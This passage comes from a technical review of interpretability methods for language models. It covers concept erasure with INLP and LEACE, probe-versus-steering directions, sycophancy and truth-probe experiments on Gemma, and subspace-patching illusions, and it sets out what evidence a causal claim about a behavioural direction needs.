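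Jiang applied the same method to the sequence models and measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after erasure}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

A model whose accuracy on parity falls from 98% to 60%, where chance is 50%, loses 38 of its 48 points above chance, a loss of 0.79. The table includes two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M. All figures are averages over four training runs.

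| Task | Model | Directions removed | Refitted probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Small transformer | 96 of 128 | 66% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 51% | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 54% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 64% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets | Small transformer | 100 of 128 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.59 |
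| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 42% | 0.92 | 0.42 |

On parity, erasing many directions was very damaging, although erasing one had seemed almost harmless. Jiang concludes that the models depend on the representations the probes read. On brackets, erasing random subspaces of the same size was also destructive, so a smaller subspace gives a fairer comparison. With 32 directions erased, the small transformer's loss was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

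The losses of 0.71 and 0.89 varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained models across both tasks reached chance within the budget of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from full erasure. They could also be too high, because INLP may have removed other information that the models needed. Removing random directions is a weak control for this, since a strong signal survives the removal of most random subspaces.

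Jiang erased the parity label at or near the last layer. That label is also the answer the model has to give, so the model could hardly give it after losing it so close to the output. For a behaviour like sycophancy, the equivalent would be to erase the choice between "Yes" and "No" just before the model writes it. It is harder to show that the model needs some earlier piece of information, such as whether the user has expressed an opinion.

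### Why one direction is enough to erase a binary label

It took dozens or hundreds of probe directions to erase parity, yet a single direction can erase any label with two values from the view of linear probes. Belrose and colleagues proved the general result behind this in *LEACE* (2023). Let $m$ be the difference of means and $v = m/\lVert m\rVert$. Projecting out $v$ changes the difference to

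$$m - (v\cdot m)\,v = 0,$$

so both classes now have the same mean, $\mu$. Consider any linear predictor $\eta = w\cdot h + b$ and any loss $L(\eta, y)$ that is convex in $\eta$, as the usual training losses are. For a convex function, the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction (Jensen's inequality). Within each class, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\eta, y)\mid y\right] \;\ge\; L\left(\mathbb{E}[\eta\mid y],\, y\right) = L(w\cdot\mu + b,\; y).$$

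The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $w\cdot\mu + b$ for every activation. Averaging over the two classes shows that no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

The proof holds however the signal is distributed, whether it is all in one coordinate or spread evenly over 768, and even if the contrasts point in hundreds of different directions. With two classes, removing one dimension is always enough, so a successful one-dimensional erasure isn't evidence that a behaviour is concentrated. With $K$ classes, the differences between the means span at most $K - 1$ dimensions, and removing those is enough.

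The result also explains why Jiang's probes recovered. Let $w = S^{-1}m$ be the best linear probe when both classes have the same within-class scatter $S$. Ablating the probe's direction changes the difference of means to

$$m - \frac{w\cdot m}{w\cdot w}\,w,$$

which is zero only if $w$ and $m$ are parallel. Otherwise a share $1 - \cos^2(w, m)$ of its squared length remains. Nabi's probes had a cosine of about 0.73 with the difference of means in the middle layers, so ablating one of them would leave about 47%.

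In the example $h = (y, y)$, the difference of means is (2, 2), and projecting it out leaves (0, 0) for both values of $y$. The signal was one-dimensional, but the probe's direction was the wrong one to remove. Uneven noise can cause the same problem. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second, the best probe weights the coordinates 4 to 1. Ablating that direction still leaves a refitted probe with 97% accuracy, whereas ablating the difference of means reduces it to chance.

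The number of directions that INLP removes therefore doesn't measure how many dimensions a signal occupies. Even for a signal that lies on one line, if every new probe had a cosine of 0.3 with the remaining difference of means, 39% of that difference's original squared length would be left after ten steps. Likewise, the 20 to 100 deception directions that Boxo and colleagues found don't show that deception occupies that many dimensions.

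LEACE itself is a way of equalising the means with the least possible change to the activations. For a binary label, it simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h - \bar h)}{w\cdot m}\,m,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. It uses the probe's direction to measure how much of the signal an activation contains, and then subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

### What changes with a more precise erasure

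Using fewer directions changes the conclusions of earlier experiments. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. Word prediction was 94.1% accurate before any erasure:

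| Property erased | After INLP | After as many random projections | After LEACE | After as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random projections, so the collapse in accuracy did not show that BERT used those properties. INLP had needed more than 760 projections in a 768-dimensional space. LEACE needed at most 45 and always did more damage than the random control. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the collapse under INLP suggested. This is a good reason to repeat Jiang's parity experiment with the difference of means, which would require removing only one direction instead of 140 or 255.

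The erasure method also affects which layer seems important. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the two classes better than chance even when their means are equal. Suppose every activation without the behaviour has a score of 0, while 90% of those with it have −1 and 10% have 9. Both classes average 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. A refit check should therefore report accuracy and AUROC as well as the loss, especially if outliers are present. It should also use new examples, because projection equalises the means exactly only for the examples used to calculate them.

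### The sycophancy experiment

*Gotta Catch them all* reports the most striking gap between a subspace being sufficient for a behaviour and being necessary for it. Gemma 2 9B responded to 948 situations involving social pressure, each time playing a neutral character or one of three sycophantic ones: warm, ingratiating or afraid of conflict. Each paired contrast was a sycophantic character's activation minus the neutral character's in the same situation. The study then used PCA to find the main directions of each sycophantic character's contrasts.

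To test whether the top eight directions were sufficient, the researchers projected the average contrast onto them and added the result to neutral runs at layer 18. This recovered 0.98 of the full behavioural shift for the ingratiating character and 0.86 for the warm one, but only 0.40 for the character afraid of conflict. The standard deviation was 0.34 for the ingratiating character but about 2.3 for the other two, so only the first result is reliable. The researchers added only a single vector, so these results don't imply that sycophancy requires eight dimensions.

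To test necessity, they removed the top 32 directions from sycophantic runs and measured the change in the next-token prediction by its KL divergence:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{zeroed}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}$ comes from removing 32 random directions and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{zeroed}}$ from setting the layer's whole output to zero. The claim that removal changes behaviour by less than 7% comes from layer 22, where the score was below 0.07 for all three characters. At layer 18, where adding directions had worked well, the score was at most 0.0025.

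These scores are relative to the effect of zeroing a layer, which disrupts everything the model does, so they aren't shares of the sycophantic behaviour. Suppose switching from a sycophantic character to the neutral one gives a divergence of 0.5, zeroing the layer gives 10, and random removal has no effect. A subspace whose removal made the prediction fully neutral would then have a necessity score of 0.05. Dividing by the divergence between the sycophantic and neutral runs would have been more informative, and scoring complete replies would have been better still.

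The experiment also fails the refit check. After removing the top ten directions, the researchers trained new probes to identify which of the four characters the model was playing. The probes still distinguished neutral runs from sycophantic ones every time. At layer 18, they identified the three sycophantic characters correctly 29 to 41% of the time, averaging about 34%, which is close to chance for three options. The ten directions seem to have contained most of the linear information about which kind of sycophancy the model was showing, but not about whether it was being sycophantic at all. If the PCA centred the contrasts, it could have missed much of the shift common to all the situations.

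A better test would remove the three differences in mean activation between the sycophantic characters and the neutral one. Removing three dimensions is enough to linearly erase a label with four values.

### Redundancy, recomputation and nonlinear encoding

The study plausibly attributes its low necessity scores to redundancy. The simplest example is $h = (y, y)$, if later layers can use either coordinate. We can test this explanation by removing components separately and together. If two components can substitute for each other, removing either one should do little, while removing both should do much more damage than the sum of the two separate effects.

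The study tested pairs of attention heads in this way, and its results don't clearly show substitution. Removing heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 together changed predictions by only 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls them redundant backups, but backups should give a ratio well above 1. We would expect a low ratio if the two effects partly cancel. Another pair in the same layer had a ratio of 1.74, but that isn't clear evidence of backup either, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Two equal effects in the same direction therefore give a ratio of 2 without any interaction between the heads.

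Another explanation, especially likely here, is that later layers recomputed the removed information. The researchers removed directions only at the last token of one layer, so attention in later layers could still read the instructions describing the character from the prompt. Training new probes on those layers would show whether the information had come back.

Researchers usually deal with recomputation by ablating at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did the same in an 80-layer model for a behaviour it calls derailing. It computed the direction at layer 40 on half of the items, then repeated the experiment with the other half. Ablating the direction cut derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies. The direction clearly matters,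 but it isn't the only cause, because some replies still derailed. Jiang used a stricter control, random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction, and found that ablating them had almost no effect in the models tested.

Erasing one direction may not remove the information from every layer, because the difference of means changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit a separate erasure for each layer in order, using activations computed with the earlier layers already erased. They used this procedure, called concept scrubbing, to remove part-of-speech information from seven language models. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces had no effect. In Pythia 6.9B the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 a model would get from token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information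 shouldn't make a model worse than that, so scrubbing every layer must have done other damage.

The last explanation is that the information survives in a nonlinear form. Suppose activations with a behaviour are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those without it are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four equally common. Both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE removes nothing, and no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. But the product of the two coordinates is +1 with the behaviour and −1 without it, and a feed-forward block could easily compute something similar.

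One of Jiang's parity models may be an example. Removing 23 directions from its last layer left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, close to chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. Only the output stage follows that layer, so the model had little opportunity to recompute the answer. The output stage may have used a nonlinear signal, or a faint linear one that the probe missed. Jiang also trained small neural networks as probes, which beat linear probes by at most 0.75 percentage points in the layers of interest. But linear probes were already at least 99% accurate there, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would remain after an erasure.

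A network can learn a nonlinear code for a variable if the linear one is repeatedly erased during training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained a small network while repeatedly erasing a variable from one of its layers. The network kept using the variable in a form that a linear probe couldn't recover, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the variable's variation. This was a single training run under constant erasure, so it doesn't show that ordinary language models encode behaviours this way. It is still a good reason to include a nonlinear probe in the refit check, although the probe can rule out only the codes it can learn.

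## Are the directions that detect a behaviour the ones that produce it?

The best probing direction is the one that separates two groups of activations most reliably, while the best steering direction is the one that later layers respond to most strongly. We expect some overlap between the two because a model has to represent something to act on it, but a direction can be excellent for one purpose and useless for the other.

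### How a good detector can be a poor steering direction

The best linear probe is $w \propto S^{-1}m$, where $m$ is the difference between the class means and $S$ is the within-class covariance. A small steering step along a unit vector $v$ changes the behaviour score in proportion to $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. This change depends on how the layers after the steering point respond, not on $S$.

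Suppose that sycophancy raises the first of two coordinates by 2 and leaves the second alone, so $m = (2, 0)$. Both coordinates also vary with the topic, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto S^{-1}m \propto (1, -0.9).$$

The second coordinate contains no information about sycophancy by itself, but the probe can use it to estimate and subtract the topic's contribution to the first coordinate. This raises accuracy from 84% with the first coordinate alone to 98.9% with both.

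Suppose later layers produce sycophancy in proportion to the sum of the two coordinates. A step of length 1 along $m$ raises the sum by 1, while the same step along the probe's direction, (0.74, −0.67), raises it by only 0.07. If later layers instead computed $h_1 - 0.9h_2$, the probe's direction would be the best one to add. We can't use the activations at this layer to tell which case we are in, because the two cases differ only in the later layers.

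A probe and a difference of means can even be nearly orthogonal when they come from the same labels. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, their cosine similarity can be as low as

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1 + \kappa}.$$

If the variances in 4,096 dimensions fall off as $1/i$, then $\kappa$ is 4,096 and the minimum cosine is 0.03. A small cosine therefore doesn't show that the two directions come from separate features.

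### Values in questions about climate change

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) report a nearly complete separation between detection and control in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They labelled 1,255 questions about climate change for four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the ethics of the future. They computed two directions for each value in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One was the weight vector of a probe that detected whether a question involved the value. The other was a contrast direction, the average change in activation when they told the model to answer as someone who holds that value.

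The probes had a mean F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.78. This overstates their performance, because 91% of the questions had the accuracy label. If F1 was calculated with labelled questions as the positives, always answering yes would score 0.96 for accuracy, above the probe's 0.93. The probes for the other three values did clearly better than always answering yes.

Across layers 8 to 28, the mean absolute cosine between matching probe and contrast directions was 0.025 to 0.037, compared with 0.012 for random vectors. Pan and colleagues consider this no better than chance, but there is probably some real overlap, because the cosine for accuracy at layer 20 was 0.093, about six times the standard deviation for random directions. Even there, less than 1% of either direction's squared length lies along the other.

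They conclude that the directions that detect a value aren't the ones that steer it, and call the probe directions causally inert. Their steering results don't support this very well. A language model compared steered answers with unsteered ones and judged which put more emphasis on each value, with ties counting as half:

| Model | Direction added | Steered answer emphasises the intended value more | Steered answer emphasises the other values more |
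|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Contrast | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Contrast, corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contrast | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contrast, corrected for overlap | 52.9% | 48.9% |

In the smaller model, the probe directions steered as well as the uncorrected contrast directions. In the larger one, where the researchers measured the cosines, neither set had much effect. The contrast directions steered better only after the researchers corrected for their overlap with one another. The correction subtracts enough of the other three directions to make the added vector orthogonal to them. In the smaller model, the cosines between the contrast directions were 0.54 to 0.87, apparently because they all contained a general shift towards giving opinions.

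The two sets of directions also came from different comparisons. The probes distinguished questions that involve a value from questions that don't, while the contrasts compared two ways of answering the same question. A question about flood defences in poor districts involves social justice however the model answers it. The low cosines may therefore reflect a difference between two variables rather than between two methods of finding the same one. Computing a difference of means from the probes' own labels would help separate these explanations.

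### Which features carry a truth probe's effect

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used the same task for detection and control. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". At layer 20, an existing truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting the probe's direction out of the residual stream flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction also affects behaviour.

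They then asked which parts of the direction produce the effect. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features gives the approximation $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. The researchers ranked the features in two ways:

- by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$
- by the average size of the gradient of the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" with respect to $f_i$

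The two rankings shared 22 of their top 200 features, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Sets of 16 features were then ablated by subtracting each feature's contribution $f_i d_i$. The last column of the table gives the relative change in the probe's own score.

| What they ablated | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features that best reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
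| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The best-aligned features flipped about a third as many answers as the full direction. In a second set of runs, they flipped 6.8% of answers. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings, so their weaker effect wasn't because they were small.

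Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. Feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's score, so a feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5, while one with an alignment of 0.05 and an activation of 40 contributes 2. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, they found 16 features that flipped almost as many answers as the full direction. They selected these features only for how well the features reproduced the probe's score, without using the model's answers. These features also shifted the probe's score the most. In this model, then, what the probe detects seems closely related to what drives the answers, and the problem seems to lie mainly in using the probe's weights alone to identify the features.

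The flip rates can't be added up as shares of the effect, though. Ablating the top 96 features that appeared in both rankings flipped 31% of answers, more than ablating the full direction did. Ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

The flips were also very one-sided. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the 16 features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features carry evidence for "True", so removing them favours "False". But features that favoured the word "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern. Having the model answer with other labels, such as A and B, and swapping their meanings would help distinguish the two explanations. So would setting each feature to its average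 instead of zero, which removes the variation between statements without shifting every answer in the same direction.

### Structural Specificity Testing

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tests whether a steering vector for a concept represents that concept. If it does, its decomposition into sparse-autoencoder features should include the feature for that concept more often than chance would predict. Shukla calls the method Structural Specificity Testing and applies it to 950 concepts, four ways of building steering vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B.

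The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most about 4 of 950 concepts (0.4%). None of the 20 combinations of method and layer beat chance after Bonferroni correction. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed without gradient descent seemed to align better with the autoencoder's features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax.

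This could count against the vectors or against the autoencoder's features, but there are good reasons to doubt the features. In *AxBench*, a benchmark that supplied some of Shukla's concepts, difference-of-means directions were among the best at detecting concepts in Gemma 2 models, while sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at detection or steering. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) point out that, without further assumptions, training an autoencoder isn't guaranteed to recover the underlying concepts, and that one feature may mix several of them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that its own decomposition of difference-of-means vectors isn't unique. The result depends on the autoencoder's size, starting weights and training sample, although different starting weights produce broadly consistent concepts.

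A vector can also fail the test even if it contains the right feature. Suppose the two sides of a contrast differ by 5 in the concept's feature and by 6 in each of 30 formatting features. The concept's feature then ranks 31st in the vector. Adding the vector could still produce the concept if later layers respond much more to that feature than to the formatting features.

The formatting result counts against some of the vectors because it suggests that the texts used to build them differed in more than the concept. The near-orthogonality of the trained vectors is weaker evidence. To first order, a vector's effect on one behaviour score depends only on its component along the gradient $g$. Training could therefore produce any of a huge number of vectors with the same effect, most of which overlap little with any particular feature.

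The test needs a positive control. Researchers could pick texts in which a known feature is active, compute a difference of means from those texts, and check whether the test recovers that feature. If it usually did, the 0.4% would be strong evidence that ordinary steering vectors don't correspond to concept features; otherwise, we could conclude little about the vectors from it. Without this control, I think the result mainly shows that we can't use a dictionary of features to check what a steering vector represents.

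### The subspace-patching illusion

A direction can also change behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. Patching along a unit vector $v$ from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

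$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

If the output changes as though $B$ had $A$'s value of some feature, it is tempting to conclude that $v$ represents that feature.

Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The output is always equal to $x$, and the three units have very different roles:

| Unit | Can a probe read $x$ from it? | Change in output from adding 1 | Output after setting it to zero |
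|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Yes | 0 | $x$ |
| $h_2$ | No | 2 | $x$ |
| $h_3$ | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The first unit, $h_1$, is disconnected because no later computation uses it. The second, $h_2$, is dormant because it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third, $h_3$, carries the signal from input to output. Probing alone can't distinguish $h_1$ from $h_3$, and steering alone would favour $h_2$.

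Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $h_3$ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along $h_1$ alone leaves the output at 1, because nothing reads that unit. Patching along $h_2$ alone also leaves it at 1, because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs. But patching along their combination, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt 2} = (3, 2, 1),$$

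and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch writes half of that difference into the dormant unit, which then changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to someone, whom the model correctly names as "Mary". They trained one direction in the hidden units of a feed-forward block, and another in the residual stream, so that patching along either would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the model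 came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

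The direction in the block lost most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of it. This is fairly reassuring for research on behavioural directions, most of which uses the residual stream. However, steering is more likely than patching to act through dormant routes. Patching along $h_2$ has no effect because its value never differs between inputs, but steering can change that value by adding to it.

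### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. They regard the effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations, since activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer doesn't read.

Their main argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects the good direction in the three-unit network, which is $h_3$'s direction, (0, 0, 1). Only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so the connected part of $h_3$'s direction is its projection onto that line, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the full direction from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the connected part raises it to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

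That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length, but patching along a subspace normally uses a vector of length 1. With (0, 2, 1)/√5, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the good direction keeps its whole effect. But the supposedly illusory direction has the same connected part apart from length, so it passes the test too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good direction does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test doesn't identify the good direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the good and illusory directions.

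Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They consider a direction that flips 4% of answers a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This is a serious weakness, because the direction could have worked without representing anything general. The objection to the 4% result is more debatable, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, and shifting the preference by 46.7% is substantial for a single direction.

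The most convincing evidence for the illusion in GPT-2 comes from comparing two patches, which doesn't require splitting the direction. Replacing every hidden unit in the block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but replacing one direction within the block nearly halved that preference. Either the block contains two signals that normally cancel out, or the one-direction patch created an effect that the block doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, because similar directions probably exist in every feed-forward block between two parts of the model that communicate a feature. In either case, the effect of replacing one direction is a bad guide to what the whole block contributes.

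### What a causal claim needs beyond geometry

A causal claim needs an intervention that keeps the activation within its normal range. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how much such an intervention can add to the evidence from a probe. They trained small transformers to find the digit at position $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$. For example, 255 in base 16 is 15 sixteens and 15 ones, so the digit at position 1 is 15. The natural method is to compute $N/B^D$, round down and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. A linear probe on the token for $D$ explained 96% of the variation in $N/B^D$, which suggests that the model uses this method.

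The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from that token with what they would have read from another prompt. If the output used the quotient, changing any of the three inputs in the other prompt should have changed the answer. Changing only $N$ or only $B$ never changed the answer, while changing only $D$ gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output therefore uses only the digit position from this token, even though the token also contains the quotient. A search for the attention routes the model needs also found that the three inputs mostly stay separate until they reach the output positions.

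Showing that the model needs the direction also requires ablating it, then refitting a probe to confirm that the information is gone. Failed steering is inconclusive. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a representation in a Gemma model that probes could read but that had no effect when used for steering, and notes that this result might be specific to the last token at layer 18.

The effect should also be specific to the behaviour. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, note that researchers have done little to test whether steering changes only the intended property, especially when other behaviours are closely related to it. The angle between two behaviours' directions only modestly predicts how steering one affects the other, so measuring it can't replace such tests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*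 (2026) proposes testing an intervention on problems that the model already gets right. If a model wrongly calls some valid arguments invalid, steering it towards "valid" will appear to repair its reasoning, but will also make it accept invalid arguments that it used to reject. The paper found that steering often creates this general bias towards one label.

These requirements suggest a fairly simple experiment for sycophancy. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt in which the user gives no opinion, and replaces only the activations' component along the behavioural direction with the one from a matching prompt in which the user states a false belief. If the direction carries the user's influence, the model should become more likely to agree with that belief. Copying the component from a prompt that differs only in topic or length should change nothing. The patch also should not make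 the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions.
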